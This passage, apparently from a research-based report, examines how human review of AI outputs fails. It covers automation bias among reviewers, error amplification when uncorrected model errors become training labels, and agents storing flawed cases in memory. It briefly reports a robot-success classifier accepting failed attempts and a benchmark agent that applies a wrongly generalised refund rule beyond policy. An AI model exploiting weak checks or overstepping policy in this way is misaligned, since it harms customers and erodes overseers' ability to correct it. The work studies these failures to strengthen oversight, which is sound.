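If the assistant's volume of output triples while its error rate halves, and reviewers miss the same share of errors, customers receive 1.5 times as many errors as before (3 × ½ = 1.5).

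Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of errors, because the same number of people would have a third of the time for each output. The last column of this invented example therefore assumes that the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%.

| | Before | Three times the volume, same care | Three times the volume, less time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 150 | 150 |
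| Errors caught | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 60 | 90 |

The business logs exactly 60 corrections in the first and last columns, although the number of missed errors has more than doubled.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices that time pressure has this kind of effect. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These examiners were judging people's applications, so the effect of workload is not specific to reviewing AI outputs.

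Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff would absorb 2.6 years of growth. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review at patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people submit. A business can usually decide how many cases its own assistant handles, although it cannot stop customers from using AI to write more claims and complaints.

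### Who reviewers think wrote the draft

Some firms now present AI systems as colleagues, with names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart.

About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in an experiment, and the team analysed results from 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the stated author varied at random. Some read that they had used an AI tool, others that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written them.

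Across all managers, the label made no significant difference. It did matter among those whose firms already listed AI agents on the chart. In that group, managers who read "AI employee" had an average F1 score of about 0.37, compared with 0.44 for those who read "AI tool". The paper reports this as a 16% drop in "error catching", but F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, and both fell. The share of errors caught fell from about 37% to 30%. The "human employee" label caused no comparable drop.

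The same managers also felt less responsible for the documents. Under the "AI employee" label, they assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. They also asked for a second review 72% of the time, compared with 50% under the "AI tool" label. Many of these requests were sensible, because the experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had caught less than half of the errors, as most of them probably had. But a second review helps only if the second reader checks properly, and they may not if they assume that the first reader did.

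These results need confirmation. The draft is preliminary, and if the survey share held among the 713 managers whose reviews the team scored, the subgroup had only about 160 people, or about 55 per label. Firms that put AI on their organisation charts differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by firm size, industry or use of AI. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention a comparison by organisation chart, but the detailed analysis plan is not public. A cautious firm could still avoid the "employee" label with little effort and name a person who answers for each assistant's work.

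*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI grader. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. A list told the teachers which of the five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

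When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were further from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as coming from an AI (1.59 points away on average) than from a colleague (1.39 points). That is a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%, but the paper's regression estimate is 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

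Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as able and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers generally rated the AI grader lower than the human one. The effect is more useful to a business than the explanation. If claims staff behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct an assistant that wrongly refuses claims than a colleague who does the same. However, each teacher marked one imaginary exercise and had nothing at stake beyond a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey.

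### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

The best-documented remedies come from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

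The control group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light-style signal. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one worked. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it pointed physicians to the doubtful cases as well as reminding them to be careful. If all the models shared a mistake, the light could turn green for a wrong recommendation and make the physician less careful. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a very small benefit.

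Another idea is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot anchor them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. In both groups, the AI also summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

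| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| Own view first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then own view | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI than with the usual resources, whether they formed their own view first or saw the AI's output first. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. A heart-sound trial in November 2026 also found no benefit from forming a view first.

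The physicians' early answers may have affected the AI in turn. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. The AI received the physicians' answers along with the case, so its second opinion was probably not independent. A business that wants two separate judgements should therefore not show the reviewer or the AI the other's answer until both have finished.

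Everett and colleagues measured the quality of diagnoses, not how many AI errors physicians caught, and they did not plant errors. Forming a view first might still help when the AI is wrong, which is when protection from anchoring matters most. It also takes longer, since the reviewer does the work twice, so a business would probably reserve it for a sample of cases or for high-stakes decisions.

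A warning takes less effort than either remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports in its full title that a warning "mitigates human acquisition of AI bias". Its participants were non-experts working on a simulated medical task. The marketing and sales professionals described earlier missed important flaws despite a warning on every task. A general warning gives people a reason to look for errors but doesn't show them where to look, and staff who see it on every screen may soon ignore it.

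### When review makes good output worse

All of these remedies aim to make reviewers intervene more often when the assistant is wrong, but reviewers can also intervene when it is right. In a randomised trial by Ali Merali with more than 500 professionals, human review reportedly lowered the quality of strong model output towards average. This could happen without any obvious mistake, because a reviewer who edits every draft towards what they would have written will make drafts worse if they were better than the reviewer's own work, even while improving weaker ones.

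Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, and colleagues studied hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of them on its own. According to Wharton Human AI Research, radiologists with the tool did about as well on average as those without it. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as separate evidence, although these were often based on the same information as their own judgement.

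In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI working alone scored highest on average, but its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

The harm from false corrections grows as the assistant improves, because there are more right outputs to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. If f is the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change, review removes more errors than it adds only when:

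e > f/(c + f)

Suppose reviewers fix 60% of wrong outputs and spoil 2% of right ones. Review then adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 3.2% of outputs are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, review fixes 60 and spoils 18. If only 10 are wrong, it fixes 6 and spoils about 20, so customers receive about 24 wrong outputs instead of 10. Below the 3.2% threshold, review does harm even if it costs nothing, unless the errors it removes are much more serious than the ones it adds.

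One response is to review only where people are likely to help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied how people use AI predictions when checking facts. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also relied too little on its predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy in the study let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the gain came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

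That policy works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A confident error would reach the customer unreviewed, so a business that divides cases this way still needs to audit a sample of the cases handled automatically. It also needs to check its reviewers' edits, or an assistant trained on them may learn to write ordinary replies instead of excellent ones.

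## When uncorrected errors become training labels

When a reviewer upholds a wrong refusal, the retailer's records list the refusal as correct, and a later update can train the assistant to repeat it.

Early research on this problem dealt with hospitals. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated clinicians who always adopt a model's predictions, and found that the model's false positive rate "grows uncontrollably" with the number of updates. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) named this process error amplification and defined it formally. The term means that a model gets worse because its own errors have corrupted the data used to update it. A label is the recorded answer that training teaches a model to reproduce, and a contaminated label is one the assistant's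 own output has altered.

### The label rule and the retraining step

In terms of the refund example, let y be the truth about a claim: 1 if it is ineligible and 0 if it is eligible. The model gives each claim a score f(x) between 0 and 1, based on its features x, and flags the claim if the score reaches a threshold τ. Let ŷ be the label that the business records. The rule is:

- If y = 1, then ŷ = 1.
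- If y = 0 and the model flags the claim, then ŷ = 1 with probability p, and otherwise ŷ = 0.
- If y = 0 and the model does not flag the claim, then ŷ = 0.

Here, p is the probability that a false positive becomes the recorded answer. Where reviewers are the only safeguard, p is the share of false positives they miss. For simplicity, only false positives corrupt labels under this rule, but Adam and colleagues note that the same results hold in reverse if false negatives do so instead.

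Retraining then chooses the weights θ that best reproduce the recorded labels:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of L(ŷ, f(x)) over data collected while model θₜ was in use

L measures how far a score is from the label. The formula contains ŷ but not y, so training rewards the model for matching the record, whether or not the record is correct. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an eligible claim scores 0.51. The model flags it, the reviewer upholds the flag, and the business records a 1. Training then pushes the score for such claims from 0.51 towards 1. Similar claims that scored just below the threshold may then cross it, and their labels can become contaminated too. Over many updates, the model comes to predict its own earlier outputs instead of eligibility.

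Whether a mistake survives an update depends on the share p of errors that reviewers miss and on the threshold τ. Suppose the assistant wrongly flags all gift returns, which are eligible, and cannot tell one gift return from another. The records will then show a share p of gift returns as ineligible. A model trained only on those records would give every gift return a score of about p, and would flag them all again if p is at least τ. With a threshold of 0.5, the error persists if reviewers miss 60% of the wrong flags, but disappears after one update if they miss 40%. With a threshold of 0.3, it persists in both cases.

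### The refund example after review

In the refund example, reviewers reversed 45 of the assistant's 90 wrong flags, so p is 0.5. Assume the 20 ineligible claims the assistant missed are found later, perhaps through a check of past payments, so the 45 wrong refusals are the only wrong labels left.

| Measure | According to the records | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible share of all claims | 145 of 1,000, or 14.5% | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
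| Precision | 125 of 170, or 74% | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| Recall | 125 of 145, or 86% | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | 45 of 855, or 5% | 90 of 900, or 10% |

The assistant looks better on the records by every measure. If the 20 missed claims never came to light, its recall would appear to be 100%, because every ineligible claim in the records would be one it had flagged.

These figures improve as reviewers get worse. If P is the true precision, the precision calculated from the records is:

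P + (1 − P)p

In the next table, the assistant and the claims stay the same, and only the reviewers' work changes.

| Wrong flags reversed, of 90 | Wrong refusals | Precision on the records | Ineligible share on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 47% | 10% |
| 81 | 9 | 52% | 10.9% |
| 45 | 45 | 74% | 14.5% |
| 9 | 81 | 95% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 90 | 100% | 19% |

If precision on a dashboard rises from 52% to 95% only because reviewers have stopped reversing the assistant's mistakes, a manager could still reasonably think the assistant has improved. The manager may then cut review further, which would raise the figure again.

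The retailer can't estimate how many of its labels are wrong from the records alone. It also needs a false positive rate measured on clean data and an independent estimate of how much reviewers miss. Let g be the assistant's actual false positive rate multiplied by p, and let n be the number of claims recorded as eligible. The expected number of wrong labels is n × g/(1 − g), which here is 855 × 0.05/0.95, or 45. The formula doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

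Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar inflation with real people. In their experiment, 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, and a majority vote decided which of 20 labels applied. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

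GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of people who worked alone, and 0.79 when the same labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of the open model Llama 3.1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people reviewed its own suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

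Agreement among reviewers offered little protection against errors. All five people chose 38% of GPT-4's suggestions when the software highlighted them in advance, up from 8% when it didn't. A second model might not have helped much either, because GPT-4's and Llama's choices overlapped more with each other (F1 of 0.62) than with those of people working alone.

These tasks were subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been as good as the labels they replaced. Schroeder and colleagues did not retrain a model on the results. Suggestions would probably influence trained claims staff less when they apply a written rule, but the experiment shows that a business cannot measure an assistant fairly against answers from people who have already seen its output.

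### Simulations on hospital, income and credit data

Adam and colleagues tested error amplification by corrupting the labels in real datasets. The largest part of the work used records of 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston to predict which patients would die within 48 hours. The test was based on a scenario in which the model wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. The team trained models on records from 1996 to 1998 and updated them every year. They repeated some tests on data about the incomes of 49,000 people and the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants.

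Most of the simulations set p to 1, meaning that nobody ever corrected a false positive. They therefore show a worst case, closer to full automation than to a loop with effective human review. The main performance measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Developers often choose the classification threshold that gives the highest F1 score at launch. On the three datasets, that choice produced false positive rates of 19% (hospital), 12% (income) and 36% (credit). A slightly lower F1 score would have allowed a much lower false positive rate. On the hospital data, a threshold with a 9% false positive rate led to better models on average after 2002 than the one with 19%. Adam and colleagues recommend simulating a series of updates before launch and choosing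 the threshold with the best average result. If there is too little data for this, they suggest choosing the threshold with the lowest false positive rate that still leaves the model useful.

Before launch, teams usually test a model by hiding its predictions from staff. This trial cannot reveal the problem, because hidden predictions do not change any labels. The safe false positive rate also varies by task. A 1% rate corrupts 0.99% of all records if 99% of cases are negative, but only 0.01% if 1% of cases are negative.

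A model's capacity is its ability to fit complicated patterns, including accidental ones. The team compared logistic regression, a simple method, with neural networks of up to four hidden layers. With an initial false positive rate of 10%, capacity made no clear difference. At 20%, the deeper networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression. The deepest network had performed better on clean labels once it had enough data, so a business that compares models on clean data could pick the one that deteriorates most after deployment. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data, reduced the deterioration substantially.

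A large language model has far more capacity than any of these networks, so fine-tuning could probably teach it even intricate patterns in what reviewers miss. But its general knowledge might make it less likely to learn labels that contradict a written policy. Simulations on small classifiers can't show which effect is stronger.

**Update frequency.** Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones when the model trained on all the data collected so far, including the original clean data, but significantly more when it trained only on a sliding window of recent cases. For example, suppose the retailer has 10,000 clean claims and adds 1,000 a month, of which 45 are mislabeled. After six months, 270 of all 16,000 labels are wrong (1.7%), compared with 225 in a window of the latest 5,000 (4.5%).

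A later test suggests that discarding old data is risky even when no labels are contaminated. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) predicted severe high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. Models trained only on the latest batch of data fluctuated more than models trained on all past data. A random sample of past cases, no larger than an average batch, worked about as well as the full set, so a business may not need to keep everything. But it does need to relabel or remove old cases when its rules change, because a refusal that was correct last year may be wrong under this year's returns policy.

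**Which errors people correct.** Adam and colleagues compared two models in a way that is particularly relevant to human review. They corrected a random half of the false positives from one model, which had a false positive rate of 20%. They made no corrections to the other, whose higher threshold gave it a false positive rate of 10%. Both had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model with random corrections performed considerably better over the years.

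The reason is that the two methods leave different errors in the records. If the retailer raised its threshold until the assistant made 45 wrong flags instead of 90, it would remove the 45 with the lowest scores, and the records would still label the 45 with the highest scores as correct. Random reversals leave some correct labels at every score level, so the training data includes corrections even to the assistant's most confident mistakes.

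This result is another reason not to send reviewers only the outputs an assistant is uncertain about. But real reviewers do not correct errors at random. In the emissions experiment, they caught most misspelled or invented numbers but fewer than a third of the figures that broke the rules. A business whose reviewers follow that pattern would probably get less protection than the simulation suggests.

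### Removing contaminated labels

One remedy is to find the wrong labels and delete them before training. Adam and colleagues tried three methods: looking for flags with low confidence, checking whether a model improves when a record is left out, and Data Shapley, which estimates each record's contribution to a model's performance. On the income data, all three methods beat chance at finding labels they had flipped at random. Labels flipped by error amplification were harder to find, and on the credit data no method did better than chance at finding them.

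Random mistakes are easier to detect than contaminated labels because they conflict with similar cases. A contaminated label fits the pattern the model has already learned, so it is unlikely to stand out.

Cruder methods did better in the tests of repeated updating. On the hospital data, the best of them was to discard every case the model had flagged. For the retailer, this would mean discarding all 170 flagged claims, including the 45 reversals. Of the 830 claims left in the new data, 20 (2.4%) would be ineligible, compared with a true rate of 10%. Older data would reduce this distortion, but the retailer would still lose every correction its reviewers had made to a flag, which is a serious drawback in a loop meant to learn from corrections.

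The next best method gave each record a weight according to how well it agreed with a clean validation set. It needed the most computing power, and it slowed learning when there was no error amplification to prevent. Adam and colleagues recommend a cheaper adjustment, adapted from work by the economist Jerry Hausman and colleagues on survey errors. During training, it replaces the model's score f(x) with:

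a + (1 − a)f(x)

Here a is the chance that the business records an eligible claim as ineligible. The adjustment assumes from the start that some positive labels are wrong, so each one pulls the model less strongly towards certainty. It improved stability on the hospital data and, to a lesser extent, on the income data. One weakness is that it uses the same a for every eligible claim, whereas error amplification is concentrated in the kinds of claim the model already gets wrong.

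None of these methods supplies the missing correct labels, so some newer systems rely on independent ones. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026) describes a labelling system for railway rescheduling that checks its performance after every round on a test set labelled by people.

### Similar problems with different causes

A deployed model can get worse for several reasons, and the right response to one may be harmful for another.

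| Problem | What happens | How the model looks on the records | Effect of retraining on recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification | A wrong output becomes the recorded answer | Better than it is | Reinforces the error |
| Ordinary drift | The cases or the rules change | Worse than at launch, correctly | Usually helps |
| Training on generated text | The model's writing becomes an example to imitate | Depends on the test | Can exaggerate its habits |
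| Averted outcomes | A correct warning prevents the event it predicted | Worse than it is | Teaches the model that the warning was unnecessary |

Models are usually retrained because of drift. Wikimedia's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025) found that the precision of its Revert Risk model fell by about 1% a year, and recommended retraining at least annually. That advice makes sense if the new labels are sound. With error amplification, the same schedule trains the model on its own mistakes, and a business watching for a fall in measured precision may never see one.

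A model's output can enter the training data for its next version without anyone reviewing it or deciding to include it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had a small language model complete sentences and retrained it for 13 rounds, with the model supplying 80% of the new examples. The average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the software searched for the most probable wording, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it drew words at random according to their probabilities. An approved letter from a drafting assistant is both a label and generated text, so training on it may spread its turns of phrase through later letters along with any factual error.

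Averted outcomes are almost the reverse of error amplification, and Adam and colleagues exclude them from their definition. Suppose a phone company predicts that customers in one group each have a 60% chance of leaving. It offers them all a discount, and only 10% leave. The prediction was right, but the records now make such customers look loyal. An updated model scores them at 10%, so the company withdraws the discount, and 60% leave. The next update restores the 60% score, and the cycle repeats.

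Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the mathematics of such cycles. Let ρₑ be the risk score for a given kind of case in round e. Each new score depends on the last through a function h:

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

A higher score leads to more action, which lowers the risk in the next set of records, so h slopes downwards and therefore has exactly one fixed point, a score that reproduces itself. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up swinging between two values unless they start exactly at the fixed point. If h is shallow enough, they converge. For instance, if the phone company adjusted the discount to the score so that h(ρ) = 0.6(1 − ρ), the scores would run 60%, 24%, 46%, 33%, eventually settling at 37.5%.

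A settled score accurately predicts only what happens when the company acts on it. It does not show how likely customers are to leave without a discount, and Liley and colleagues prove that using it does not always make the best use of a limited budget. They also show that fitting the model more accurately can worsen its observed performance, so a business might reject a real improvement. One of their remedies is to withhold scores for a random group of cases, though that group then gets no benefit from scoring.

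Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated averted outcomes using the records of 130,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To test retraining, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and, after each period, updated a model that predicted death. They varied the share of the model's correct warnings that saved a patient.

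Even when only 5% of correct warnings did so, one retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly did not flag, fell from 44% to 27%. Performance was relatively stable after one or two updates. Recording which patients were treated because of a prediction, or leaving those patients out of the training data, recovered only part of the lost performance.

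A drop of that size from so few saved patients is surprising. The simulation also assumes that staff neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as low risk, and that these patients then have the bad outcome. These harmful predictions may account for part of the drop.

Vaid and colleagues also found that one model can spoil data for another. If a model that predicts kidney injury helps doctors prevent it, some patients who would have died survive, and a new mortality model learns from the altered records. When half of the kidney warnings worked, the mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the findings are "equally applicable outside of health care settings". The same mechanism may well apply elsewhere, for example where a fraud model and a credit model draw on the same customer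 files, but the study tested only hospital data.

### When a loop improves despite wrong labels

Training on unreviewed human decisions can reduce errors as well as amplify them. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a firm that cannot observe the correct answers and trains each new model on decisions that people made with the previous model's advice. Each model improves on the last if those decisions are better than the advice, until people can add nothing more, but quality keeps falling if the decisions are worse. In both cases the firm sees its model agree with its staff, so it cannot tell whether quality is rising or falling.

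To see which path was more likely, the team had 1,408 people solve packing puzzles, choosing items to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit. Some received suggestions from models of different quality. With suggestions worth 72% of the best possible value, people reached 89.4%. With suggestions worth 92%, they reached 92.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A firm that started with the weakest model would therefore be expected to climb to about 92%.

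This is encouraging, but the team estimated the path without retraining models on participants' answers. Participants could also see the total value of their own solution and of the suggested one, yet they sometimes submitted the worse of the two. A reviewer of refund claims has no such number for checking quality immediately.

The refund example shows how this optimistic account and error amplification can both be right. The assistant alone made 110 errors: 90 wrong flags and 20 missed claims. After review and the later discovery of the missed claims, 45 errors remained in the records, all of them wrong refusals. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one, but it would have learned to make those 45 wrong refusals. In the hospital simulation, by contrast, p was 1, so updates added wrong labels with no human corrections to offset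 them.

Perfect reproduction is unlikely, though. The assistant flags eligible claims because it has trouble distinguishing them from ineligible ones, and a record that reverses some of those flags and confirms others may not help.

Taori and Hashimoto give a condition under which the total distortion stays limited, however many updates follow. In each round, people label m new cases without the model's help, and the model labels k. Let δ be the most by which training can shift the share of some label away from its share in the training data. If δ does not grow as data accumulates, the model's distortion never exceeds:

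δ × (m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. The condition that keeps δ small is called consistent calibration.

In one experiment, half of the pictures in a dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Accuracy improved in both cases because the model had more training data.

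A second dataset, made up of pictures of activities, gave very different results. About 70% of the people in it were women, but the first model already labelled 90% of them as female. With an initial δ of about 20 points and 80% of new labels from the model, the formula's limit is 100 points, which is too high to constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as female.

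Whether a model preserves the balance in its data depends on what it does when it is unsure. If two-thirds of a set of pictures show nurses and one-third show doctors, and the model can't tell them apart, a model that always gives the most likely answer will label them all as nurses, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its frequency will preserve the balance. An assistant that flags claims at a fixed score threshold is more like the first model, since it flags either all or none of the claims with the same score.

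The retailer's assistant flags 17% of claims although 10% are ineligible, a gap of 7 points. If δ stayed at 7 points and staff labelled half of the new claims without the assistant, the formula would limit the distortion to 14 points. But labels from reviewers who see the flag before they decide do not count towards m. If every claim passes through the assistant first, m is zero and the formula sets no limit on the distortion.

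### Evidence from systems in use

Real cases are harder to study than simulations because the correct answer is often unknown. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Nikhil Malik of Zestimate, the house price estimate on the property website Zillow. Malik found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate. Although this is a business example, the people who act on the estimate are buyers and sellers, not staff assigned to check it.

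More recent work on robots suggests that errors in a feedback loop need not grow steadily. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a classifier judges whether a robot has completed its task and learns from new attempts as the robot improves. On average, it accepted 5% of failed attempts as successes in the first generation and 32% in the sixth, but the rate rose and fell in between and afterwards.

Retraining caused only some of the wrong acceptances. In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. A copy frozen before the loop began also accepted the two failures that the paper shows, so the robot had found an existing weakness. In three other generations, retraining did cause wrong acceptances, because the classifier accepted failures that the frozen copy rejected. Each of these generations followed a round whose data contained no failures. A business whose reviewers stop reversing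 wrong outputs would create a similar record, with no outputs marked as errors.

The most direct estimate from a deployed system comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict when patients on medical wards will deteriorate. For their 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The team used the findings to set realistic values for a simulation of retraining. In the simulated scenario that best matched actual use, the model's alerts prevented about 10% of the outcomes they predicted.

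The estimated loss was less than 2% of AUC per retraining, far smaller than the drop in the Mount Sinai simulation, but the losses add up. At 2% per retraining, five retrainings would lower AUC by about 10%. A hospital that retrains yearly would reach that loss in five years, and one that retrains monthly would reach it in five months. Retraining without patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the loss.

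CHARTwatch is reassuring about correct alerts that prevent harm, but its figure does not apply to wrong refusals that a retailer logs as right. To estimate the loss from those refusals, the retailer would need to know how many wrong flags its reviewers uphold, which its records cannot show.

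## When errors are stored in an assistant's memory

An assistant can learn a mistake without retraining, from material it stored during earlier work. This material usually consists of case records or rules. A case record describes the request, the steps the assistant took and usually the outcome. A rule is a lesson that a model has inferred from one or more cases, such as "ask for the order number before checking a refund". The model tends to imitate the records it retrieves, and the record of the new case may then become an example for later ones. A bad record can affect the next customer, whereas a corrupted training label has no effect until the next training run.

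### Storing past cases

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of what to store affects three AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified types of attack from network traffic. None did office work. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with fixed weights. They started with 100 to 180 stored cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, reading one to four similar past cases for each task.

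The team compared four storage policies:

- **Fixed memory.** The agent kept its initial cases and added none.
- **Store everything.** Every finished task went into memory, right or wrong.
- **Store what a model approves.** A language model judged each result. For the health-records agent, this check was only the agent's own signal that it had finished.
- **Store what a perfect reviewer approves.** Only results that passed a comparison with the true answer went into memory.

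The table shows success rates, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Store what a perfect reviewer approves | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

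For the first two agents, storing everything was worse than having no loop. The health-records agent ended up with 24 times as many cases as it started with and answered fewer questions correctly. For the third agent, the difference was three tasks in 1,200.

The weak reviewer nearly doubled the success rate on health records but lowered it on driving. It let many failures into memory on both tasks. The driving agent succeeded on about 741 of its 2,000 tasks, yet its memory grew by 981 cases, so at least 240 of those cases, about a quarter, were failures. The same calculation for health records suggests that more than half of the added cases were wrong. That memory still helped, perhaps because code that gives a wrong answer can contain useful steps. A business therefore can't tell whether a weak check is better or worse than none without testing it on its own task.

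In the fourth policy, which Xiong and colleagues call "human" evaluation, software rather than people compared each result with the known answer. Real reviewers would do worse, since they miss errors and sometimes reject good work.

These results occur because when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. They measured both similarities throughout the runs and found that the two rose together, including with two larger models. The property is useful when the stored output is right. But as a memory grows, close matches become more common, so the agent copies more of its contents, including errors.

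To isolate the effect of wrong outputs, the team repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones. The agent immediately did better. The gap between the ordinary and error-free runs closed under the strict policy but widened over time under the two policies that let many failures into memory, as the agent copied flawed paths and stored the results.

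Deleting bad cases from memory later helps only if results are judged reliably. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that had repeatedly led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. When results were judged against the true answers, deletion raised success on health records from 38.89% to 42.65% and on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. When the weak model judged the results, success on network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. A business that uses the same weak check for storing and deleting may keep bad cases and delete good ones.

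The damage from a stored error also depends on what else is in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of assistants that remember text and images, inserted wrong values into stored records. Failures rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by 10 points when other records or images did. In the main test, 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. A reviewer who checked only that an answer had a source would therefore have passed nearly all of them.

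### Turning cases into rules

Rules are shorter than case records and can apply to requests that look quite different from the original. This makes a good rule more useful than a single case, but it also lets a bad rule affect more requests.

An assistant can store a wrong rule even if every case behind it was handled correctly. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful memories, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then gives them to customers who signed for their goods, although different rules apply to those customers under the returns policy. Only feedback review could stop the agent from storing such a rule, because the refunds for lost parcels were correct.

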